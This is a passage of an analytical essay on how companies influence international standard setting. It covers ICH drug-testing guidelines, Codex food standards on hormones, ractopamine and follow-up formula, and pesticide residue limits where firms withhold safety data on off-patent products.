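If a company scientist led the drafting, a regulator takes over for step 3. Regulators therefore make the final decision, but on a text that companies helped to write. Before the reform, regulators could send a finished guideline back for more consultation if an industry association strongly objected. Patients' groups can comment at step 3, like anyone else. People involved in ICH told Berman that these groups lacked the scientific expertise for a seat.

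### What the 2015 reform changed

IFPMA (2015) announced the reform, which gave ICH its present legal form, in October of that year.

The reform set written rules for when members cannot agree. Each member normally has one vote, but company associations have none on guidelines, according to slides published by PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. A company association can therefore no longer block a guideline by withholding its agreement, if the regulators are willing to vote.

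ICH now has its own secretariat and charges fees to its members, including the regulators. The research-based companies contribute, but they no longer pay for everything.

The regulators of Brazil and South Korea and the American biotechnology association BIO became members of ICH in November 2016 (Brennan, 2017, *ICH Offers Updates on New Members, Progress on Guidelines*). Nigeria and South Africa followed in November 2025 (SBE News, 2025). No patients' or consumers' organisation is a member.

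The international association of generic makers joined ICH in June 2016. Until then, its experts could attend a working group only by invitation. Now it can propose topics and name experts, and in 2018 the Assembly elected it to the Management Committee. It must win re-election to keep its seat, while the three founding associations have permanent seats. Berman wrote in 2017 that generic makers were still far from equal, and they still are when it comes to committee seats.

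They have made a real gain, however. To sell a generic, a company must usually show that it delivers the same amount of the drug into the blood, at the same speed, as the original. Countries required different studies to prove this. In 2024 ICH adopted a common method for ordinary tablets and capsules, its first major guideline written mainly for generics.

### Shorter tests for new drugs

The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed have argued since the early 2000s that ICH lowered safety standards while claiming only to harmonise them. These are the main changes in dispute, all from the 1990s:

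| Requirement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Longest general toxicity study in rodents | Up to 12 months | 6 months |
| The same in another species, usually dogs | 12 months in the United States, 6 in Europe | 9 months, though Europe still accepts 6 |
| Cancer tests in animals | Long studies in two species, rats and mice | A long study in one species, usually rats, and a short test, usually in mice |
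| Treatment of patients in trials before approval | 12 months | 6 months for most |
| Urgent reports of side effects | Most agencies included some that were expected or not serious | Only serious and unexpected ones |

Abraham's strongest objection to the shorter trials, as Berman reports it, is that regulators had seen evidence that about a quarter of the serious side effects in year-long trials arose after the first six months. But the guideline still calls for companies to treat at least 100 patients for a full year, which Abraham's criticism omits. That is enough patients to detect common late reactions, but probably not rare ones. If a drug harmed 3% of patients, the chance that all 100 would be unharmed is about 5%. If it harmed one in 500, the chance would be 82%.

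Fernand Sauer, the Commission official who had promoted ICH from the start, replied that the reductions followed wide consultation and scientific study, and that Europe and Japan had always considered the shorter tests adequate. This is a reasonable answer if Europeans had come to no harm under the shorter tests, but Sauer's reply, as Berman summarises it, does not compare harm across the regions. Sauer also effectively conceded part of the criticism. Where the regions differed, ICH could have adopted the stricter rule everywhere, but it often chose the laxer one or a compromise. Abraham and Reed (2003), in *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines*, suggest that ICH turned permissive past practices into future scientific standards.

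In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, Abraham and Reed extend the argument to toxicology in general. They question whether patients gain from quicker access to new drugs that companies have tested less. That depends on the drug, since a patient with an untreatable cancer may well accept the risk, but someone with mild hay fever probably should not.

### How ICH replaced the long mouse study

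Cancer testing is the critics' strongest example, because there was little to harmonise. By the late 1970s regulators in all three regions already required long studies in both rats and mice, typically lasting 18 to 24 months.

These studies matter because some drugs cause cancer without damaging DNA. Quick laboratory tests on cells detect DNA damage but miss these drugs, and tumours develop too slowly to show up in clinical trials. Companies and European regulators nevertheless proposed dropping the mouse study. They argued that tumours in mice were a poor guide to the risk to humans and did not affect regulators' decisions. The FDA refused, arguing that a drug that causes cancer in two species is the most likely to cause it in people.

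In 1997 they compromised by letting a company replace the long mouse study with a six-month test on genetically engineered mice. These animals carry a gene linked to cancer, or lack one that suppresses tumours, so a carcinogen should give them tumours much sooner. ICH's experts acknowledged that nobody had yet validated the new tests for this purpose.

*Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* (Abraham and Ballinger, 2012) traces what happened next, using documents and 53 interviews with regulators, company scientists and others. Industry ran the validation programme, which cost 35 million dollars. Thirty companies, mostly drug makers, provided the core funding, and all nine members of the steering committee came from industry. The programme did not consult the WHO's cancer research agency, an obvious source of expertise; one of the programme's leading supporters explained that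 the agency was "political".

The choice of test substances reflected the companies' greatest fear, a false alarm about a profitable drug. Only six of the 21 substances caused cancer in humans. Laboratories ran 32 tests on those six in mice, which detected the carcinogen in 17 cases (53%), missed it in nine and gave an unclear result in six. The tests were much better at clearing the 15 substances that did not cause cancer in humans. A former FDA scientist said that regulators would have chosen different substances but went along with the selection.

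Regulators accepted the results, although Britain's expert committee on carcinogenicity concluded that none of the new tests could replace the long mouse study. The 53% figure covers only six substances and describes the mouse test alone, so it does not mean that half of all carcinogenic drugs would reach patients. Companies must still run a long rat study, and American government researchers found that the two tests together detected more carcinogens than the mouse test alone.

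Experience with real drugs was more worrying. By the mid-2000s, companies had submitted results from the most popular type of engineered mouse for 17 drugs in the United States and five in Europe, and only one result was positive. Yet most of the 16 drugs with negative results in the United States had tested positive both in rats and in laboratory tests for DNA damage, so the mouse test was probably failing to detect carcinogens.

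Regulators then asked for 25 mice of each sex at each dose instead of 15. If a drug gives tumours to 10% of mice that would otherwise have none, the chance that no mouse in a group develops one is 21% with 15 mice and 7% with 25.

Abraham and Ballinger call this a partial capture of the FDA and a fuller capture of European regulators, from which the regulators recovered once their reputations were at risk. Regulators and companies say they were learning together as the science developed. The request for more mice fits both accounts. But the validation results had shown the weakness years earlier, which makes the delay harder to explain as learning.

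The companies meet part of Carpenter and Moss's test, because they wanted the change, worked for it and got most of it. The test also requires proof of harm to the public, and nobody has identified a drug that injured patients and that the old mouse study would have stopped.

### A stricter trial of the next reduction

ICH later considered whether companies could sometimes skip the long rat study too. According to van der Laan (2023), in *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity*, European regulators gave the number of animals and the cost as reasons to revisit the rules. The idea again rested largely on industry data. A review of 182 drugs from 13 members of the American association suggested that companies could often predict a negative rat study from shorter tests.

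This time regulators tested the claim themselves. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies had to predict the result of a rat study before they knew it and say whether the study was worth doing. Regulators from up to five agencies judged each prediction without knowing the company or the drug. ICH's industry experts could not attend these discussions, because the data belonged to their competitors.

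In 31 of the 45 cases they completed, companies said the rat study would add nothing. At least one regulator agreed in 24 of the 31, but all the regulators agreed in only 12, or 27% of the 45 cases. If companies had decided alone, they would have skipped more than twice as many studies as all the regulators agreed were unnecessary.

The regulators also made mistakes. They agreed with one company that its heart drug was very unlikely to cause tumours, but rats given the drug developed uterine cancer at about twice the exposure expected in patients. A six-month study had already found enlarged uteruses, which the regulators now treat as a warning sign. In August 2022 ICH changed the guideline so that companies can omit the rat study for some drugs if they present enough other evidence.

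Companies had the same seats in ICH during both episodes. The main difference was that regulators designed and judged the second test, so companies' formal position alone does not determine their influence.

### Rules for new drugs applied to generics

Other critics complain that ICH's standards are too high. The WHO reviewed their effect on countries outside ICH at a meeting in September 2001 and published its report in 2002. According to *The Distributional Effects of Transnational Pharmaceutical Regulation* (Berman 2012), the WHO was most concerned about the quality guidelines, which cover matters such as impurities and factory procedures. ICH had written them for new drugs, but regulators also applied them to generics. The WHO found that the guidelines added significant cost and that the extra safety was unproven. If local producers had to withdraw essential drugs because they could not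 comply, the harm to health could far exceed any risk from the lower standard.

The costs of new requirements fall unevenly. Berman's 2011 paper gives industry figures of 1.3 billion dollars to develop a new drug and 2 to 3 million to develop a generic. A requirement that costs 1 million therefore adds less than 0.1% to the cost of a new drug, but between a third and a half to the cost of a generic. The company that sells the original drug gains if the generic arrives late or never, so it benefits when a requirement raises its rivals' costs.

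Berman's claim that experts agree generics do not need ICH's standards is too sweeping, because a poisonous impurity is as dangerous in a copy as in the original. In 2018 regulators in many countries recalled generic versions of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, after finding a probable carcinogen in the active ingredient. The claim is more convincing when applied to paperwork and expensive equipment that do little to make a simple, well-known drug safer.

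There is some evidence that small producers suffered. Reed found that Romanian drug makers closed because they could not afford to rebuild their factories to meet European manufacturing rules. India shut down state-owned vaccine makers that failed the WHO's manufacturing standard, often because of poor documentation. But large Indian exporters of generics could meet the standard and gained access to foreign markets. The standards therefore often favored large producers, including some generic companies, over small ones.

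It is uncertain how much ICH contributed to the closure of local producers. Its manufacturing guideline covers active ingredients, while most of the rules for factories that make finished medicines came from elsewhere. Reed finished the Romanian research in 2002, two years before, by Berman's account, the EU added ICH's guideline to its manufacturing rules. Berman found no firm evidence that patients went without medicines after the closures.

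There is also no direct evidence that the founders wrote the guidelines to hurt generic makers. Berman cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who found that large brand-name firms had favoured international manufacturing rules since the 1970s, partly because these raised their rivals' costs. His finding establishes a motive, but it concerns the WHO's rules before ICH existed. For impurities, it was the European authorities who extended ICH's guidelines to generics.

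Universities faced a similar problem with ICH's guideline on clinical trials. ICH wrote it for companies seeking approval of new drugs, but academic researchers had to follow it too, partly because medical journals expected them to. Berman cites an estimate that starting a comparable trial now costs five to twenty times as much as in the 1990s, although the guideline is only one of the causes.

### How ICH's standards spread beyond its members

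Aid money gave countries outside ICH a reason to follow its standards. The Global Fund, which pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, bought medicines for these diseases only if the WHO or a "stringent regulatory authority" had approved them. Regulators qualified as stringent based on their links to ICH. A manufacturer in Nepal that supplied only its own country could therefore lose sales there to a foreign company. Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reported that the WHO proposed a new definition after ICH opened its membership.

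In May 2014, governments at the World Health Assembly, the WHO's annual meeting, argued about whose standards to follow. One resolution called for stronger national drug regulators, and ICH's critics feared it would push developing countries towards ICH's guidelines. Another concerned copies of biological drugs, which companies make in living cells. Under the WHO's 2009 guidelines, which drew on European and ICH texts, companies were generally expected to run a clinical trial comparing the copy with the original. Some developing countries considered this an unnecessary barrier to cheaper medicines.

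The Assembly asked the WHO to update the guidelines. The WHO published the revised version only in 2022, and accepted in it that such a trial is often unnecessary if other evidence is good enough. This suggests that the countries that complained had a reasonable case, but it does not prove that the old rule was wrong in 2009, because laboratory methods had improved since then.

Trade agreements add legal pressure. The European Union's agreements with Singapore and Vietnam list ICH among the bodies whose standards the parties should use as a basis for their drug rules, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. The WTO gives Codex a similar status in food safety. But Codex is open to nearly every country, while ICH had written most of its guidelines before Singapore or Vietnam could join.

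### What harmonisation saved

ICH has clearly reduced the duplicate testing it was founded to prevent. Repeating a trial that has already answered the question exposes patients to risk for no scientific benefit, so patients gain from this reduction even if companies don't pass on their savings. Since the early 2000s, companies have also been able to use a common format for most of an application, instead of arranging the same results differently for each regulator.

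Fewer animals die as well. A traditional pair of long cancer studies used more than 1,200 animals. Over the past two decades, companies have most often met the FDA's requirement with a long rat study and a six-month mouse test, which needs far fewer, according to *Rationale and Roadmap for Developing Panels of Hotspot Cancer Driver Gene Mutations*. In 1991 the founders also agreed to stop requiring a test that measured the dose that kills half a group of animals.

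It is harder to say how much sooner patients got new drugs. American approvals became much faster in the 1990s, but the FDA also began charging companies fees in 1992 and used the money to hire reviewers. The short mouse test saved about $750,000 per drug, a tiny part of the cost of development. Abraham and Ballinger point out that an extra year of sales under patent could be worth a billion dollars. But companies still had to finish the long rat study, so the shorter mouse test would have brought a drug to market earlier only if the long mouse study was causing the delay.

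Lower prices are the least certain benefit, because the price of a drug under patent depends more on what health systems will pay than on what the tests cost.

### What a founding seat gives

ICH's founding companies could put a subject on the agenda and help write the draft before the public saw it, whereas a lobbyist usually reacts to a regulator's draft or tries to influence it from outside. This also makes the companies' influence difficult to measure, because comparing the published draft with the final text misses whatever they had already put into the draft.

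Companies have a weaker position under American law than in ICH. The FDA can consult committees of outside experts on its guidance, but these committees only give advice, their membership must be balanced, and members are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Berman concludes that companies have more power in ICH than would be considered legal or appropriate within one country.

*The Role of Domestic Administrative Law* (Berman 2011) examines the FDA's rules for its staff's work with outside standard setters. Under these rules, a private standard-setting project must not be designed for the economic benefit of any company or group, and anyone interested must be able to comment without paying. ICH allows comments, but only after companies and regulators have agreed on a text, so an outsider has to persuade both of them to reopen it.

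ICH's defenders told Berman that the company experts were scientists who cared more about their reputation among other scientists than about their employers' profits. That concern probably restrains them from defending bad science in public. It restrains them less where the evidence is uncertain and honest scientists could choose either test, because they can then support the one that suits their employer without risking their reputation.

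Companies with a seat in ICH cannot force a regulator to agree. The FDA refused to accept cancer tests in only one species, so the companies had to settle for the engineered mice. But if they had only lobbied the FDA to drop the long mouse study, it could have said no and kept its rule. In ICH, the companies made the proposal jointly with European regulators, in a body the FDA had joined to reach agreement, and the FDA ended up accepting the engineered-mouse test, which nobody had validated.

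## Company staff in national delegations: food standards at Codex

Drug companies co-founded ICH with regulators, but only governments are members of the Codex Alimentarius Commission. Food company staff still attend its meetings in large numbers.

### Two ways into a meeting

A company can ask a government to include its staff in the national delegation to Codex, or it can join a trade association that has observer status. Staff in a delegation can help write the country's position, and can cast the country's vote when they stand in for the head of the delegation. Observers have no vote, but they can join the working groups that draft Codex texts. Berman notes that Codex admits business associations and public-interest groups as observers under the same rules.

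Large companies take part in Codex through both national delegations and industry associations. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* (Silva, de Castro and colleagues, 2022) covers the Codex nutrition committee from 2009 to 2019. At various times in that period, Nestlé had staff in the Swiss, German, Kenyan, New Zealand and Australian delegations, and Danone had staff in the French, Dutch, Thai and Chinese ones. Nestlé also belonged to all 22 member associations of International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI), which represents the baby-food industry as an observer at Codex. Nestlé could therefore try to shape the positions of several governments as well as ISDI's.

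Exporting countries have a further advantage, because the country that hosts a committee also chairs it. *Industrial meat in Canada, growth promoters, and the struggle over international food* (Smythe, 2024) reports that the United States has hosted the committee on veterinary drugs and Canada the one on food labelling.

### How many company staff attend

*Cracking the Codex*, a 1993 report by Natalie Avery, Martine Drake and Tim Lang for a British alliance of food campaigners, gave the first well-known count of industry representatives in Codex delegations. Avery (1993) summarised the results in *Diet for a Corporate Planet*. Between 1989 and 1991, industry supplied 81% of the non-governmental members of national delegations, and public-interest groups supplied 1%. Nestlé had 30 people in delegations, while only 22 of the 105 participating countries sent more than 30.

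Later researchers used the lists of participants at the end of each meeting's report:

| Committee and years | People counted | Share from industry |
|---|---|---|
| All committees, 1989–91 | Everyone present | 26% |
| Food additives, 1989–91 | Everyone present | 41% |
| Nutrition, 1989–91 | Everyone present | 47% |
| Nutrition, 2009–19 | Everyone present | 42% |
| Nutrition, 2015–19 | National delegates | 28.5% |
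| Nutrition, 2015–19 | Observers | 70.8% |
| Labelling, 2019 | Everyone present | 33% |

Industry's share of the nutrition committee has changed little in thirty years. Industry staff also outnumbered health officials in the national delegations, where health ministries supplied 21.9% of the members and civil-society groups 1.1%. The figures for 2015–19 come from *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021), and the labelling figure comes from *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You* (Russ, Baker and colleagues, 2021).

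These counts probably miss some company staff. At the 2019 nutrition meeting, 11 Vietnamese delegates gave no employer. Boatwright and colleagues searched for them online and identified five as industry personnel, bringing industry's share of the delegation to 12 of 21, or 57%. Silva and colleagues put the share at 35%. They also found a Brazilian delegate who represented a university in some years and in others the International Life Sciences Institute, a group founded by a former head of Coca-Cola.

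Some of the national averages that Silva and colleagues published are too high because they leave out the years in which a country brought nobody from industry. Colombia's average falls from 64% to 35% if all eleven meetings are counted. Germany's 68% stays the same because German companies had staff in the delegation every time.

### Beef hormones and a milk hormone in 1995

In July 1995, six months after trade law gave Codex standards new force, the commission considered residue limits for five growth hormones used in beef cattle. The United States and other beef exporters wanted the limits because of the European ban on treated beef, and drug makers had the same interest. Avery reported that the Animal Health Institute, which represented American producers of animal drugs, had argued that Codex should consider science and not "socio-economic factors".

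The decision was close, according to the official record published by the FAO. Spain, speaking for the European Union, proposed waiting for a scientific conference later that year, but the motion failed by 31 votes to 28. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

At the same meeting the commission discussed bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk. Spain again proposed a delay, and this time won by 33 votes to 31. Four countries that had refused to delay the decision on beef hormones, including South Korea and Hungary, agreed to delay this one. Twenty years later the commission had still not adopted limits, even after a third assessment by its scientific advisers, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015). The makers of the milk hormone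 therefore lost in the same forum and under the same rules as the makers of the beef hormones, who had won.

### Ractopamine, by 69 votes to 67

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner and more muscular. Farmers have to keep feeding it until shortly before slaughter, so traces remain in the meat. When the Codex commission failed to adopt residue limits in 2011, the additive's maker, Elanco, then part of the drug company Eli Lilly, blamed "national interests and procedural matters", according to The Pig Site's *Codex Fails to Adopt Ractopamine Standards* (2011).

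The American government had its own reasons to want the limits. The US Trade Representative complained that the European Union, China, Thailand and Taiwan were blocking American beef and pork because of the drug. The EU replied that it opposed drugs used only to promote growth, and that questions about safety remained open. The American Institute in Taiwan (2012) quotes this reply and accuses the EU of looking for a scientific rationale after the fact.

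The commission voted three times in July 2012, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). It agreed by 92 votes to 41 to vote in secret, by 68 to 64 to decide the matter at all, and by 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. If one country had switched from yes to no, the final vote would have been tied. The EU had asked for secrecy, although the European Community's observer had condemned the secret ballot of 1995.

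Eight of the American delegation's 24 members were advisers from outside government. But each delegation has one vote whatever its size, so extra staff could help only by persuading other countries.

It is hard to show that the decision harmed consumers. According to the FAO (2012), the independent experts who advise Codex had found that residues at these levels would not affect human health. The limits were also stricter than those in the United States. Much of the opposition was about how farmers should raise animals, which the exporters considered irrelevant to a food-safety standard.

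Smythe, who observed Codex meetings and interviewed negotiators, sees this argument over relevance as itself a contest for power. She borrows three categories of power from the political scientists Jennifer Clapp and Doris Fuchs. Instrumental power is direct lobbying, structural power comes from size and market share, and discursive power is the ability to set the terms of a debate. If only the safety of the meat counts, objections about animal welfare fail no matter how many people hold them. The exporters never fully won that argument, since almost half of the voting countries still opposed the limits.

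Smythe also argues that governments' positions reflect the interests and power of meat producers, processors and drug companies. This is plausible for Canada, which exports more than half of its pork. But a country that exports so much pork would want fewer import bans even if no drug company had lobbied it.

The standard helped the companies less than they had hoped. The EU, China and Russia kept their bans, and many Canadian pork producers gave up the drug to keep their export markets. In *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, Alemanno and Capodieci (2012) questioned whether a standard adopted so narrowly should carry the same weight as one adopted by consensus.

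The commission has since repeated the pattern with zilpaterol, a similar drug made by Merck. In 2012 the EU opposed even starting a safety assessment, saying it would block the limits anyway. The commission adopted the limits in 2023, again after a vote, as Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023) reported.

### Twenty years of talks on genetically modified food

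Companies that sold genetically modified crops did not want Codex to adopt anything on labelling. According to GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic modification, they feared that shoppers would avoid labelled food, as many Europeans already did. The United States, with varying support from Canada, Argentina, Australia and others, repeatedly tried to end the talks. These countries exported food and did not want importers to demand special labels.

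In 2011 the commission finally adopted a short text by consensus. The text compiles existing Codex provisions relevant to such labels and acknowledges that countries take different approaches. It does not recommend labelling, but a country that requires labels can cite it in a trade dispute.

Berman considers the long delay a plausible case of representational capture and writes that the consumer view eventually prevailed. The second claim overstates the consumers' success, because the companies avoided any international call for labels. It is also uncertain that capture explains the delay, because although industry observers greatly outnumbered consumer groups, a few determined governments with trade reasons of their own were enough to prevent consensus. The delay did not stop the EU from requiring labels in the 1990s, but it probably mattered more to smaller countries that feared a trade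 complaint.

### Follow-up formula

Follow-up formula is a milk product for children older than six months. The World Health Organization has long called it unnecessary and also objects to cross-promotion, in which a company gives its infant formula and its products for older children similar names and packaging, often numbered 1, 2 and 3. Advertising the products for older children then also promotes the infant formula, even in countries that ban infant formula advertising. Kenya and Tanzania told the nutrition committee that similar labels had led people to give babies the wrong product.

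Exporting countries had a lot at stake in the Codex standard, which dated from 1987. Worldwide sales of formula products reached $55.6 billion in 2019. Russ and colleagues found 245 occasions between 1995 and 2019 when WTO members questioned or challenged other countries' formula rules, or negotiated over access to their markets. When Thailand planned to restrict marketing, five exporting countries raised objections over 20 months, often citing Codex. Thailand then dropped its proposed ban on advertising food for young children and cut the maximum prison sentence for breaking the remaining advertising rules from three years to one.

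New Zealand, a major dairy exporter, proposed revising the standard in 2010, and later led the work with France and a third country. By the end of 2019 the committee had settled most of the disputed points:

| Issue | What ISDI or its allies wanted | Committee's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-promotion | No ban that used the term | Term removed; labels may not refer to infant formula, but no explicit ban on a similar design |
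| Minimum protein per 100 kcal | 1.65 g | 1.8 g |
| Products with less protein | "Scientifically substantiated" | Clinical evaluation, judged by public authorities |
| Carbohydrate per 100 kcal, ages 1–3 | Up to 14 g | Up to 12.5 g |
| Added sugars, ages 1–3 | No ban on sucrose and fructose | Both banned |
| Structure | Separate standards for the two age groups | One standard in two parts |

According to Boatwright and colleagues, the 14-gram limit came from an expert report that Nestlé, Danone and other formula makers had helped to fund. Six countries cited the report, which shows how company-funded evidence can reach a committee through governments. The committee still chose a lower limit.

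Companies did not always agree. Dairy suppliers wanted more protein in the products, while some other manufacturers wanted less, so the higher minimum benefited part of the industry.

Going by the table, the formula makers lost more often than they won. But cross-promotion may have mattered more to them than all the other issues combined, because it affects how they can market their whole range. The commission adopted the standard by consensus in 2023. The standard's title uses "product for young children" for the toddler drink, although ISDI had wanted "formula" or "formulated" in the name.

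### Did company delegates change the outcome?

Boatwright and colleagues list which countries took which side on labelling. Delegations that included company staff were about twice as likely to argue for the position the industry preferred (15 of 21) as those without company staff (8 of 22). These totals, calculated here from the list, leave out countries that took only a mixed position.

Trade could explain much of this difference. The 15 included the United States, New Zealand, Australia and France, which had exports to protect regardless of who was in their delegations. The European Union sided with the industry on cross-promotion, although it had no company staff in its delegation at any of the eleven meetings. Company staff made up 59% of the average Swiss delegation, yet Switzerland wanted cross-promotion banned.

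The committee's turning point in 2019 is also hard to attribute to company delegates. Eleven delegations dropped their demand for a ban "in the spirit of compromise", after the labelling committee objected that Codex had no definition of the term and Australia offered other wording. Burkina Faso and Mali, which were among the eleven, had sent only government officials. Someone may have lobbied them outside the meetings, but the published reports do not cover such conversations. Boatwright and colleagues say their study does not establish causality.

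Companies may have had more influence before the delegations left home. A government that has already adopted its dairy industry's view will defend it in Codex even if no executive attends, much as bank regulators defended their countries' leading banks in Basel. Counting the company staff in delegations would miss this influence. The final votes on hormones and ractopamine can't show whether company staff affected how countries voted, because both ballots were secret. But the record of the two motions to adjourn in 1995 names every country on each side, so researchers could test this by comparing those votes with the lists of delegates, allowing for each country's exports.

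### Technical staff and conflicts of interest

Companies and some officials reply that delegations need people who understand the products. Marvin Norcross, a US delegate to the veterinary drugs committee, told Avery that many scientists in US delegations were there for their expertise and "just happen to be from industry". Melanie Miller, who had represented consumer groups at Codex, accepted that it needed some industry expertise but objected to the imbalance.

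This defence is more convincing for a large delegation, where officials can check what a company scientist tells them. Poor countries often cannot afford to send enough officials. Between 2015 and 2019, an average of fewer than five low-income countries attended each nutrition meeting, compared with about 30 high-income ones. A trust fund to help poorer countries take part sought $40 million over its first twelve years and received $18 million. In at least four delegations, the only delegate came from the food industry, so no official could question the advice from within the delegation.

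Some poor countries have found other help. Nepal and Cambodia brought delegates from civil-society groups. Two charities, Helen Keller International and the International Baby Food Action Network, helped poorer countries through the negotiations, but they depend on donations for this work.

Codex lets governments choose company employees as delegates. The independent scientists who assess additives and drug residues work under FAO and WHO rules on conflicts of interest, but the delegates who decide what to do with their findings face no comparable screening. Russ and colleagues contrast Codex with the WHO's assembly, where a committee reviews delegates' credentials and governments are supposed to send people qualified in health. They recommend that Codex screen for conflicts of interest at each stage and separate supplying data from steering the decision. Since companies can already submit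 evidence and answer questions as observers, governments could keep them out of national delegations without losing access to what they know.

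## When only the company holds the safety data: pesticide limits

Removing company employees from national delegations would barely change how Codex sets limits on pesticide residues. Companies influence these limits mainly through the safety studies they pay for. A company can also stop paying for studies, even if its own product loses its limits as a result, and sometimes it profits from stopping.

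### From field trials to a residue limit

A maximum residue limit is the largest amount of a pesticide that may legally remain in a food. The process starts when a sponsor, usually the company that makes the pesticide, sends its studies to a panel of independent scientists, the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR). The panel uses toxicology studies to work out the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could safely eat every day for life. Field trials show how much of the pesticide stays on a crop when farmers use it as the label directs. The panel estimates how much of the pesticide people would eat, then recommends a limit that covers properly treated crops. A committee of governments discusses the recommendation before the Codex commission adopts it.

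If trials on apples leave residues of up to 0.8 mg per kg, with a median of 0.3, the panel might recommend a limit of 1 mg per kg. If the acceptable daily intake is 0.01 mg per kg of body weight, a 60 kg adult can safely eat 0.6 mg a day. Eating 200 g of apples with the median residue provides 0.06 mg, a tenth of the safe amount. The panel then adds the intake from other foods.

The panel does not run its own trials. According to USDA's *Draft U.S. Positions for the 56th Session of the Codex Committee* (2025), it assessed six new pesticides, 25 new uses of existing ones and six older pesticides in 2024. Several sponsors had left out essential data, so the panel decided to prioritize complete submissions.

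A pesticide becomes due for periodic review about 15 years after its last full evaluation. If no company or government promises the data for the review, the Codex Alimentarius Commission classes the pesticide as an "unsupported compound" and may withdraw its limits. An older edition of the Commission's procedural manual allowed withdrawal within a year. The stated reason was that new pesticides are often safer and that companies stop making or supporting old ones. The manual also reserved at least half of the panel's evaluations for new chemicals, where possible.

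Farmers can keep using a pesticide that has no Codex limit if their own country allows it, but they may be unable to export the crop. The European Union and Japan, for example, apply a default limit of 0.01 mg per kg where they have not set a specific one. That is close to the smallest amount laboratories can reliably measure.

### Why a company may abandon its own product

Suppose the studies for a periodic review cost 5 million dollars. While the patent lasts, the company earns 20 million a year from the pesticide and has good reason to pay for them. After the patent expires, ten generic makers enter the market, the price falls and the company earns only 1 million a year. It also sells a newer, patented pesticide for the same crops. If the old pesticide loses its limits, enough farmers will switch to the new one to bring in another 6 million a year. By refusing to pay for the studies, the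 company saves 5 million and earns a net 5 million more every year.

The generic makers could pay instead. If each of them also earns 1 million a year, they could recover the cost in six months by sharing it, while one that paid alone would need five years. But the limit protects all of them, whoever pays, so each would prefer that the others pay.

The political scientist Rebecca Perlman developed this idea in *Regulating Risk* (2023), arguing that companies that invent new products want lenient rules for their profitable products and strict rules for their unprofitable ones. They can get strict rules by telling the regulator about an old product's dangers, or by keeping quiet if the regulator treats missing data as a reason to restrict the product. Keeping quiet is safer for a company's reputation, because if it reports a danger it may have to explain why it sold the product for so long.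 Perlman therefore expects these companies to support regular re-evaluation and generic makers to oppose it.

### Perlman's evidence from the United States

Perlman first tested the theory in an article called "For Safety or Profit?", which examined changes to American pesticide residue limits, known as tolerances, between 1996 and 2015. There were many changes to study because Congress had ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1996 to reassess every existing tolerance within ten years. Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019) reports that companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes even after Perlman accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. In the book, she also found that older pesticides were more likely to have their tolerances tightened or revoked, after controlling for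 other factors.

The companies' petitions to the EPA are more direct evidence of what they wanted. Perlman found that pesticide companies systematically asked for stricter tolerances on off-patent products and more lenient ones on products still under patent. Farm groups were no more likely to ask for stricter tolerances on off-patent pesticides than on others. This difference only weakly suggests that the companies weren't simply responding to greater dangers in old products, because farmers rarely gain from a stricter limit on anything they spray.

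In one case, Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a risky pesticide that only Syngenta sold. A company might do this out of responsibility, according to Princeton University's summary, but Perlman thinks profit is usually the main motive. A ban costs a company little if it can sell the same farmers a newer product.

The evidence on medicines is weaker. When a company stops selling a drug, others may copy it only if the FDA finds that the company did not withdraw it for reasons of safety or effectiveness. The company can therefore obstruct generic makers by criticising its own drug. Winslett (2024), in a review of Rebecca Perlman's *Regulating Risk*, reports that companies behaved as the theory predicts in nine of about 200 such cases since 2000, and got the decision they wanted in three. Companies may hold back because doctors and patients would notice. Illness is also harder to trace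 to a pesticide than to a drug, so pesticide companies have more room to choose what they reveal and when.

Perlman's history of American pesticide law shows that companies with patented products lobbied to have old pesticides re-evaluated, while generic makers opposed it. Consumer advocates and some officials also wanted re-evaluation. Economists call such an alliance "Baptists and bootleggers", because both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers for profit. The law might have passed without the companies, so their support does not prove that they caused it.

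### The same pattern at Codex

*The Internationalization of Bias* (Perlman 2023), a chapter of the book, repeats the analysis for Codex limits. It finds that Codex was at least as likely as the United States to impose stricter limits on off-patent pesticides, and that this had more to do with missing scientific evidence than with the evidence available. If American companies got their way by putting political pressure on the EPA, the pattern should be weaker at Codex, where the people who set the limits are further from any one country's politics.

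The two results are not fully independent. A company that has stopped producing studies for the EPA has none to send to Codex either, so some American decisions probably carry over. If so, the Codex result would still reflect companies' choices about data, but it would be weaker as a separate test.

An honest panel can produce this result without any lobbying. Imagine 100 patented pesticides and 100 off-patent ones, with ten dangerous products in each group. Sponsors supply data for all the patented products, and the panel correctly rejects the ten dangerous ones. For the off-patent products, sponsors supply data for only 50, chosen without regard to safety. The panel finds the five dangerous products among them, and Codex withdraws the limits for the 50 without data:

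| | Patented | Off-patent |
|---|---|---|
| Lose their limits because the panel finds them dangerous | 10 | 5 |
| Lose their limits because nobody supplies data | 0 | 50 |
| Safe products that lose their limits | 0 | 45 |

The companies with patented products no longer have to compete with 45 safe alternatives, even though the panel has made no mistakes and nobody has bribed, threatened or even met its members. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would not change this, because the bias comes from which studies the panel receives.

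This is a form of information capture, but it differs from what banks did under Basel II. A bank that understated its borrowers' risk gave its supervisor a wrong number, which the supervisor could in principle check against later defaults. A pesticide company can influence the outcome even if every study it submits is accurate, because it chooses which products to study.

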